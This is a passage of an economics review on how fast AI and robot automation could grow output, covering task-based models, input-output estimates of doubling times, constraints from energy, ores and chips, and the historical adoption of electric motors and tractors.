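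A short extension puts part of the difficulty back. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and makes the physical ones far more expensive to automate. The paradox in the title is the observation, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, that computers find seeing, moving and handling things harder than tasks people consider difficult, such as mathematics. In the version of the model with an elasticity of one, growth follows this rule:

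growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × (growth of the workforce + growth of workers' productivity)

Here β is the weight of physical work. If β is one half, computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, and the workforce and its productivity don't change, output grows by 10 per cent a year. Workers keep half of all income for as long as machines can't do some essential physical task. If automating that task is possible but very costly, computing power eventually grows enough to automate it.

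Bara gives an example in which machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92, but these dates result from a unit error. Bara first puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² operations per second, then uses the same number as the capacity per year. If the yearly figure is corrected and the other assumptions are kept, machines take over physical work after about six years. The example also covers only half a million full-time workers, and including more would make the date later. Like Restrepo, Bara measures the difficulty of physical work in computing power, so a shortage of motors or gearboxes would not slow anything down in the model.

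### If people must still do one task in twenty

Even if robots can do most physical work, people may still have to do some tasks, perhaps because the law requires it or because customers want a person. One reply to the weak-links argument is that output can still grow a lot before such tasks cause it to stall, about twentyfold if people must do one task in twenty.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers spread evenly across 20 tasks, five to each. It needs the tasks in fixed proportions, which means the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do as much of each as needed. If all 95 displaced workers move to the last task, it has 100 workers instead of five, and output rises twentyfold. If none of them can do that task, output does not rise.

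Erdil and Besiroglu give formulas for both cases. When f is the share of tasks that only people can do, output can rise by a factor of f^(1/ρ) if nobody moves and f^((1 − ρ)/ρ) if everybody does. With f at 5 per cent, the results are:

| Elasticity | Largest rise in output if no one moves | Largest rise if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 times |
| 1/3 | 4.5 times | 89 times |
| 1/2 | 20 times | 400 times |
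| 0.71 | 1,800 times | 36,000 times |

Twentyfold is therefore a sound estimate for a pessimistic elasticity combined with very optimistic retraining. It assumes that a former accountant instantly becomes as good at the last task as the people who already do it. If only one displaced worker in five could do the work, 24 people would end up on the last task instead of 100, and output would rise less than fivefold. AI instruction might shorten training for jobs such as wiring a house, but it would help less where the value depends on rare talent or a licence that takes years to earn. With an elasticity of one half, output rises twentyfold even if nobody moves to the last task, so easier substitution can make up for poor retraining.

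The share of tasks left to people is also a guess. Erdil and Besiroglu think it realistic that customers would want only people to do 5 to 10 per cent of tasks, but they say they have no good information on how many tasks will be too expensive to automate. If people had to do a quarter of all tasks, and tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, output could rise at most fourfold, even if workers retrained perfectly.

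In the example, the work of 95 people has to grow twentyfold, to the equivalent of 1,900 workers, or 19 for every person employed at the start. AI running in data centres could supply some of that work, but robots and other machines would have to do the physical part. The longer those machines take to build, the slower growth would be. A twentyfold rise over 40 years is growth of about 8 per cent a year, while the same rise in just over eleven years is 30 per cent a year.

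### Why full automation changes the growth rate

If machines can do every task, the ceiling disappears. Today's economies can reinvest their output in more factories and computers, but they can't use it to produce more workers quickly. Each new factory therefore adds less than the one before, because fewer people are available to run it. After full automation, the economy can build workers as well as factories. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of these models, describes this as the point where machines can self-replicate.

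*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes a scenario in which machines take over all tasks within 20 years. Growth then settles at 18 per cent a year, so output doubles about every four years. The rate is constant because output is by then proportional to the stock of machines. It equals the share of output that people reinvest, multiplied by the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. Many combinations give 18 per cent, such as reinvesting 30 per cent of output, producing 80 cents a year from each dollar of machines and losing 6 per cent of the machines to wear. Ruan notes that in other scenarios wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

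Erdil and Besiroglu use a higher threshold, defining explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent in a year. They think this is about as likely as not this century if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives. In one of their arguments, growth could reach that rate without new inventions because the number of AI workers could increase quickly. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000, based on the price of computing and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. At that cost, the required saving rate is about 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country.

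That $15,000 doesn't include a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this and note that an industrial robot system for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one at that price, the economy would have to save 83 per cent of its output to reach explosive growth. At $20,000 a robot, it would have to save 36 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that they say some East Asian countries have managed. The required saving rate would be lower in both cases because desk work needs no robot and one machine can work several shifts. Still, the argument depends heavily on the price of robots.

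They also reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each was to prevent it:

| Objection | Likely to prevent explosive growth? | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | The possible gains are a strong incentive to allow it |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Delays of more than 30 to 40 years seem implausible |
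| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Agencies would probably adapt |
| Research becomes too hard | Very unlikely | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| Customers prefer human providers | Very unlikely | This probably affects too few tasks |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None could replace labour in general |
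| Physics sets a limit | Very unlikely | The economy is still far below any such limit |

Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to be decisive, there can be a substantial chance that at least one is. If the five "unlikely" objections each had a 15 per cent chance of being decisive, the other four each had a 5 per cent chance, and all were independent, that chance would be 64 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the real figure is lower because the objections tend to be right or wrong together. Several, for instance, depend on a low elasticity of substitution.

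The objection that automation may be slow matters most for robots. The paper calls the difficulty of general-purpose robotics one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. Removing the data limits would remove much of that difficulty, but not the part that comes from the cost and supply of robots.

### Feedback from automated research

Besides doing existing work, AI could do research, and better technology would let the same machines produce more. Economists find that ideas get harder to discover, so doubling research effort less than doubles productivity. Using estimates for the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that productivity rises in proportion to research effort to the power 0.32, so doubling the effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent.

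This is enough for growth to keep accelerating if everything else scales up too. After full automation, an economy can double its machines, its AI workers and its research. If doubling the machines and AI workers alone came close to doubling output, the extra 25 per cent from research would push the total above double, and the economy could expand even more next time. Growth accelerates as long as doubling the machines and AI workers alone raises output by at least about 60 per cent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.68. Scarce land or minerals could reduce the exponent below that, but Erdil and Besiroglu think existing estimates put it much higher.

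In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when automation starts in one field of research. Discoveries in one field can help another, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these two kinds of feedback outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite at a definite date.

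Real output can't become infinite, so the six years are best read as the time until a limit outside the model, such as the supply of robots and factories, constrains growth. Davidson and colleagues report that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is hard to meet for physical work, where automating a task means building machines as well as writing software.

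Restrepo also lets AI do research but finds steady growth without a singularity. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy doesn't add computers any faster. Feedback through higher spending is central to the result of Davidson and colleagues. Whether growth explodes therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra money can be turned into working chips, laboratories and power stations.

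Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop within AI development is to sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These figures are judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Producing more chips has the best odds, but it also needs the most construction and equipment.

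Research has bottlenecks too. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the gain in any field depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Even if AI can suggest new cancer drugs quickly, they still need trials in patients. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a need for people, computing power or data could break the loop of self-improvement, but that higher output could ease these bottlenecks by paying for more computers and data collection. Robots that run experiments would also help ease them.

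### The speed of automation

Most of these models can't show how fast an economy would get from one state to another. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, say that it mainly describes the end state of automation and assumes that computing power will keep growing. They doubt that this growth will simply continue, since yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent between 1994 and 2003 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they argue that these face the same fundamental limits. If computing power grows slowly, the transition could matter far more than the end state.

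Other models follow the economy year by year, but the economist chooses the pace of automation in advance. Korinek and Suh assume the 20 years in their scenario, and Acemoglu assumes the 4.6 per cent of tasks in his calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a partial exception, because AI progress in its model increases the share of research tasks that AI can do. The paper distinguishes this from running more copies of the same AI. A model that treated the two as interchangeable would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early language models. But the paper covers only AI research, and a similar account of physical work would have to explain how quickly factories can supply robots and how quickly those robots learn new jobs.

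Steady automation can produce very uneven growth. If machines take over another 1 per cent of the original tasks each year, the formula for the case where displaced workers move freely, with an elasticity of one half, gives output growth of 2 per cent in the first year. Once people do only a tenth of the tasks, automating the next 1 per cent raises output by 23 per cent, and once they do only a twentieth, by 56 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow automation would delay an explosion without preventing it. Modest early growth would also be weak evidence about later growth.

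These large late gains assume that machines can do almost unlimited amounts of each automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times the present amount of work on every task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even after full automation. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of people working.

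Growth models also provide little information about how long it takes to build machines. In the simplest ones, every dollar that people save becomes a working machine at once. Erdil and Besiroglu tested delays of a few years and found that they reduced growth only slightly, but they chose the length of the delay themselves. Input-output tables provide a more direct estimate of how quickly machines could make more machines, because they record how much steel, machinery and electricity each industry uses.

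## Calculations from industrial accounts: how fast an automated economy could copy itself

If an industry made only machinery and robots did all the work, dividing the value of its equipment by the value of its yearly output would give roughly the number of years it needs to build a copy of itself. Versions of this calculation give the best-known estimates of how fast physical output could grow once AI has passed both the cognitive and the physical threshold.

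Forethought expects that growth to come in three stages. First, AI systems direct people who do physical work. Then robots and other machines replace those people, and factories can build more factories without human labour. Finally, engineers shrink the machines towards the scale of molecules (nanotechnology), because smaller machines take less time to build.

### What AI could get out of human workers

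The first stage needs only AI that can do cognitive work. Manual workers could wear phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow their work and advise them as they go. AI could also plan the work of a whole factory or coordinate hundreds of people on a building site.

Forethought multiplies three gains. Workers become about twice as productive because AI brings the average worker closer to the best. Firms become about three times as productive because they are better organised, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over their desk jobs. Together, these gains raise physical output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to tenfold. In a summary of the note, Forethought argues that this could happen within a few years, before robots contribute much.

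Tenfold is probably too high. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing the average firm with firms two standard deviations above it, roughly the top 2 per cent. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts by Damon Binder, uses more cautious figures. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Better management and other things AI could plausibly supply explain only about a third of the spread between plants. On that basis, the gain would be closer to 20 per cent.

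Raising output tenfold would also take far more machinery. A paint shop can't handle ten times as many cars, however well an AI system directs its workers. Binder's growth rates imply that US industry would only about double its output if every plant ran every hour of the week. Most of a tenfold rise would therefore have to wait until new factories were built.

### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

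For the robot stage, Forethought starts with US manufacturing. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value added (sales minus the cost of materials and services from other firms), using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. Dividing the value of the buildings and equipment by the yearly value added gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. Forethought's page has this fraction upside down and gives both amounts in billions. They must be in trillions, because manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of US GDP, which was about $26 trillion that year.

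Simple division leaves out compounding. If each new factory started producing immediately, doubling would take 0.69 times as long, or 1.4 years, although replacing worn-out machines would lengthen that. Forethought also expects a gain from running factories day and night, and thinks very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Its final estimate is about one year or less.

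Forethought also estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its purchase price. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

But that price includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made the robot. A company that normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it in one if the number of robots doubled every year. It would also have to pay extra to build new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about one year, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

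Forethought gives this second estimate less weight. The main text puts the doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years".

These figures are for today's technology, and Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. Based on experience curves in other industries, it thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. For the nanotechnology stage, it uses examples from biology, where rats can double in number in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These examples show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but not that a machine able to build all the other machines in an economy could.

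A more immediate problem with both estimates is that factories can't copy themselves without steel, electricity and builders. Mines and power stations therefore have to double too, and a power station needs far more capital per dollar of output than a factory does.

### Counting what every industry needs

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deals with this by including every industry. A made-up economy with two activities shows how the method works.

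A simple model economy has 100 identical machines, each of which can either build machines or generate electricity. One builder makes one new machine a year and uses all the electricity from one generator. The economy grows fastest with 50 builders and 50 generators, because extra builders would have no power and electricity from extra generators would go to waste. The builders make 50 new machines in a year while ten old ones wear out, so the stock grows by 40 per cent.

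Now suppose that every machine needs a robot to run it, and that a robot takes a tenth as much work to build as a machine. The 50 builders then produce about 45 machines, each with its robot, instead of 50 machines alone, and growth falls to 35 per cent. If a robot took as much work to build as a machine, growth would fall to 15 per cent. The effect of robots on growth therefore depends on how much work they take to build compared with the machines they run.

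With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what they need to replace worn-out capital. B records how much of each capital good an industry must own per dollar of yearly output, so gBx is the new capital the economy needs in order to grow at the rate g. In this equation, consumers get nothing. Only one mix of industries satisfies it with every industry growing at the same rate. The g for that mix is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced growth possible with those production methods.

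Binder took the numbers from US input-output tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, along with official records of each industry's equipment and a survey of how intensively plants run. Wassily Leontief, who developed this kind of table in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was projecting a growing economy with human workers, and an economy that doubles every year would differ much more from the one the tables describe.

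### Growth of about 0.6 a year

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these growth rates, which Binder lowered somewhat in May 2026 after revising his figures for robots and computing:

| Use of existing equipment | Free labour | Robots and computing included | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
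| Near-continuous, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

With free labour and today's use of equipment, physical output would double in 1.1 years. Including the cost of robots and computing lengthens this to 1.2 years, and running equipment almost continuously shortens it to about ten and a half months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and hot equipment would have to cool. His calculations for other rich countries give similar rates.

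None of this requires new inventions. Trammell and Korinek reach the same broad conclusion from theory: fully automating production would greatly raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not. Today's economies couldn't staff many extra factories. They consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

Full automation here means that machines do all the work in construction, mining, manufacturing and power supply. People could go on working as doctors, lawyers or babysitters without slowing the machine economy. But any tasks in production that only people could do would eventually hold back its growth.

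### What the robots would cost

Suppose a humanoid robot works around the clock at the pace of a person who costs $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $30,000 to make, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

The robot's price is an assumption. Most humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Binder notes that companies make them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, and that their bodies use much the same materials and parts as cars. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla hopes to bring its full-size Optimus below $20,000. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked at half human speed would take nine months to pay for itself. It would still be an excellent investment if it lasted a few years and the owner had work for it at night.

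A robot welding car frames could earn back its purchase price in six weeks, but the number of robots couldn't double that quickly. Building another robot takes motors, electricity and factory space, and the industries that supply those can't expand as fast as one robot can earn money. For that reason, the economy in the calculation takes a year to double even when labour is free.

Building robots slows growth only slightly because they cost little compared with the machines and buildings around them. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot-making accounts for 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent. Machinery accounts for 17 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of today's US economy, and construction for almost 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent.

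The computing estimate is less certain than the price of a robot body. Binder assumes that a computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a human brain, which would let one server replace about 130 workers. With its building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or roughly $3,300 per worker. But the estimate he relies on has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be well over ten times higher.

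Binder's table shows that, with today's use of equipment, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the economy's doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. That is a clear difference, so the table doesn't support the claim in his essay for general readers that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Even so, an economy that doubled every two years would be growing far faster than any in history.

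### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the 100-machine economy started with 90 generators and ten builders, and machines couldn't switch jobs. In the first year it would make ten new machines, just enough to replace those that wore out. It could grow only in later years, by using the new machines as builders. The United States is in a similar position, with plenty of houses, shops and offices but few factories that make machine tools.

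A simple formula gives a first idea of how long the change would take. Suppose investors put a share s of today's yearly output, Y, into a new, fully automated sector. The sector also reinvests everything it produces, so it grows at the rate g. Its capital, K, then changes according to

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing and the rest of the economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is

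K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If k is the amount of capital needed per unit of yearly output, that happens when K equals kY. Solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

The answer is 4.5 years if g is 0.6, k is 3 and s is 0.13. A k of 3 is about the ratio for the whole US economy, and an s of 0.13 is roughly the share the United States now invests in structures, equipment and housing.

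The result depends much more on g than on s:

| Growth rate g | Share invested s | Years until output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 13% | 2.8 |

Even a small initial investment soon matters less than the sector's own growth. Two of the inputs are debatable, though their errors affect the result in opposite directions. Much of today's investment replaces worn-out equipment, so the old economy would shrink if all investment went to the new sector. But a capital-to-output ratio of 3 is too high for a sector without houses or shops. A sector that can grow at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its net output must need less than two dollars of capital per dollar of output, and this lower ratio would shorten the first doubling to about 3.6 years.

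### Energy takes longer than robots

Binder also modelled the change industry by industry, using a simplified table of 71 sectors. In the model, an imaginary planner decides each year where new capital goes, and must keep every kind of consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because current US production is tiny compared with what fast growth would need. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they need a lot of capital to expand and are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect.

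Since every industry needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities as his measure of overall size. These are his estimates of how long it would take to double with near-continuous operation:

| Largest share of output saved | New capital works at once | After half a year | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
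| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With 50 per cent saving and a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. By then the economy has nearly the right mix of industries, and later doublings take about as long as they would at the Von Neumann rate. Binder rounds the same timetable to about four years for the first doubling and two for the second.

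Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers in the first years, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Old factories would reopen and might employ more people than before while the boom lasted.

In this model, the economy has enough robots for its new factories well before it has enough electricity to double in size. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. A robot that works around the clock at human speed does about as much work in a year as four full-time employees. So 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, about half the number now employed in the United States.

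That result follows partly from how Binder represents the robot industry. He combined the accounts of existing makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, which assumes that those industries can already supply every part of a robot in the right proportion. A shortage of one specialised component, such as the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, wouldn't appear in the model. Robots would also be essential despite robot-making's small share of output, since a new factory with no robots and no spare workers would stand idle. The model does show that plentiful robots would not be enough for a fast first doubling, because the economy would still have to build power stations.

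### Construction time, ores and fuel

Binder made several allowances for the limits on a real economy. These are the growth rates with near-continuous operation as he adds them one by one:

| Added to the calculation | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour only | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Dearer ores and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
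| Some output goes to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Construction time matters because half-built factories produce nothing. A factory that takes six months to build ties up its materials for about three months on average, because builders install them throughout construction. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.46 a year, doubling every 1.5 years, before the allowances for ores and consumers.

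The assumption for buildings corresponds to about a year of construction, which is reasonable by current standards, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. But it doesn't include the wait for permission to build. When Binder later gave each industry its own delay, he assumed that AI would eliminate regulatory delays entirely, which engineering skill cannot guarantee.

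Metal ores would slow growth only slightly. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they have to dig up and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron about 1.5 times as much. These increases would together reduce growth by about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. Manufacturers could also switch materials, for example from copper to aluminium in power lines.

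Oil is more of a constraint. The world has already extracted roughly half of the recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder finds that if the economy ran entirely on electricity, at costs projected for 2030, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night, so an economy running on solar would need more batteries and grow even more slowly.

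These figures suggest that the allowance for ores and fuel in Binder's table is too small. It lowers the growth rate only to 0.70 a year, although he means it to cover a cleaner power grid. If the rate is 0.45 instead, and delays reduce it in the same proportion, it falls to about 0.38, a doubling time of 1.8 years before any output goes to consumers. Binder's essay is closer to this result, with doubling times "closer to two years than one" for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

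### Chips

Computer chips could limit growth more than metals. Data centres make up only half a per cent of output in the fast-growing economy, so Binder's method treats their supply as a small expense. But a small industry can slow down a large one if extra spending can't make the small one grow faster. Chip plants are among the most complicated factories, and a single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Every robot and automated office in the calculation needs computing, so a chip shortage would affect them all.

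Binder's more detailed treatment of delays partly answers this. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gave industries such as chipmaking extra time to get a finished plant working properly. Growth was 0.68 a year, slightly higher than the 0.63 from comparable delays in the simpler version. That suggests long lead times alone needn't prevent growth if companies start enough plants early. The result is less informative about the first few years, when the industry would have to expand from its present size. The 71-sector model can't fully answer the question because it includes chips in a broader electronics sector.

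If chips were scarce, their owners would presumably use them where the chips earned most. Buyers could afford to pay many times today's price for a server that does the work of 130 people. The economy would then automate the most valuable jobs first and leave people in the rest, so the start would be slower than the model assumes.

### Methods designed for machines

Every figure so far assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies chose to suit human workers and their wages. Binder thinks better-suited methods would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. He is most confident that industry could do without the offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments it needs only because it employs people. With shorter construction times but no other changes, this would give a maximum growth rate of 0.88 a year.

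Companies would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because after ten years there would be about a thousand machines for every one today. Older methods could become attractive again. If robots made labor nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of machinery.

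Delays reduce growth by a larger proportion when growth rates are this high. If capital produces new capital at a rate a per year, but each new unit takes L years to start working, the growth rate g satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). A three-month delay reduces growth from 0.8 to 0.68 per year, a loss of 16 per cent, but from 2 to 1.4, a loss of 30 per cent. The higher rates also rest on weaker evidence. Nobody has run a modern factory with deliberately short-lived equipment throughout, and Binder warns that several of his adjustments extrapolate a long way.

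### Who would buy the output

In the model, most of the output is machines, steel and power stations, which the owners of automated factories buy from each other to expand. Output can therefore double every year even if people don't want twice as many cars every year, and even if many have lost their wages. Growth continues as long as the owners want to reinvest.

Economists often use a rule named after Frank Ramsey to estimate how much a society would reinvest. Under this rule, growth is (g − ρ)/η, where g is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. The last row of Binder's table, with growth of 0.32, matches a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. Under those assumptions, output and consumption both double every 2.2 years.

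Competition between countries could push reinvestment higher. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested only half, the first would have more than twice the industry of the second after two years. A government worried about its rival's weapons factories would find it hard to accept falling that far behind.

There is also plenty of unmet demand. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This is a strong reason to expect enough demand in the early years, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things they don't have today, or on governments competing for power. Investors would also have to expect this later demand, since nobody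 builds a factory to supply other factories without expecting someone to eventually pay for what they all produce.

### A maximum is not a forecast

The Von Neumann rate is the fastest an economy could grow with a given set of production methods, and the path towards it in the 71-sector model is the best a perfectly informed planner could find. Real investors don't know which technologies will work or how long a boom will last. They also compete for the same land and grid connections, and may wait to see how others do. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

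Past growth doesn't show how far an automated economy would fall short of the maximum rate. By Binder's calculation, the free-labour rate for the US economy of 1947 was more than twice today's, so output could have doubled in about six months. It actually grew by a few per cent a year. A shortage of workers explains much of the difference, but the accounts don't show how much would remain if the workers were robots.

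Binder replies that the profits would be too large to pass up. If one US state banned the robots, he argues, companies would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States held back, China might go ahead. He also thinks slow adoption could delay the explosion but not prevent it, and that a delay of a few years matters little when no one knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

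The first argument is weaker as long as advanced chips come from only a few countries, which could refuse to supply them. The strength of the second depends on the question. A few years matter little when guessing today when the explosion will happen, but they matter a great deal for how fast the economy would change once AI can do the work, because a four-year delay would roughly double the time until output had doubled.

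## The history of adoption: how long past technologies took to change production

American factories took about fifty years to replace steam engines with electric motors, and American farms took about as long to replace horses with tractors. A similar delay after AI passed the physical threshold would matter far more than the few years Binder allows for. Economists disagree about what caused the delays. Some blame firms that were slow to change, while others think the early machines were not worth buying. Good, cheap robots would be worth buying, but firms could still be slow to change.

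### Electric motors and the layout of factories

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers moved from this system to motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Electricity cut the energy they needed, but more importantly, it let them produce more with the same capital and labour.

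Factories had electrified about half their power before their productivity began to grow quickly. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s.

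David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Scrapping a working mill cost more than the new technology would save, so many owners attached motors to the shafts they already had, using one motor for each group of machines. This "group drive" kept the machines in rows under the shafts.

With "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. Manufacturers could build on a single storey and arrange machines in the order of production, so materials moved through the factory faster. The buildings were cheaper because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. A firm could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

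Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

But electrification coincided with other economic changes. Power became much cheaper after about 1914, when large central stations and regional networks replaced many small generators. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour. Firms were also investing heavily in new plants. David and Wright think the surge came from this combination, so its date is a poor measure of how long electrification alone would have taken.

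A humanoid robot at a human workstation is a bit like an electric motor attached to an old shaft. It could save labour without rebuilding the factory, but the aisles, workbenches and machine speeds would still be suited to people. Binder's highest growth rates come from plants designed without people in mind, which firms would have to build.

### Tractors and horses

Farmers didn't have to rebuild their farms to use a tractor, so this case is closer to a robot that works in existing surroundings. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, measure the change in two ways:

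| Year | US farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| 1960 | 72.3% (1959) | 96.6% |

In 1940 fewer than a quarter of farms had a tractor, but tractors provided almost two-thirds of the pulling power, partly because large farms bought them first. The share of farms with a tractor therefore understated the change. Four-fifths of the farms with tractors that year also kept horses or mules.

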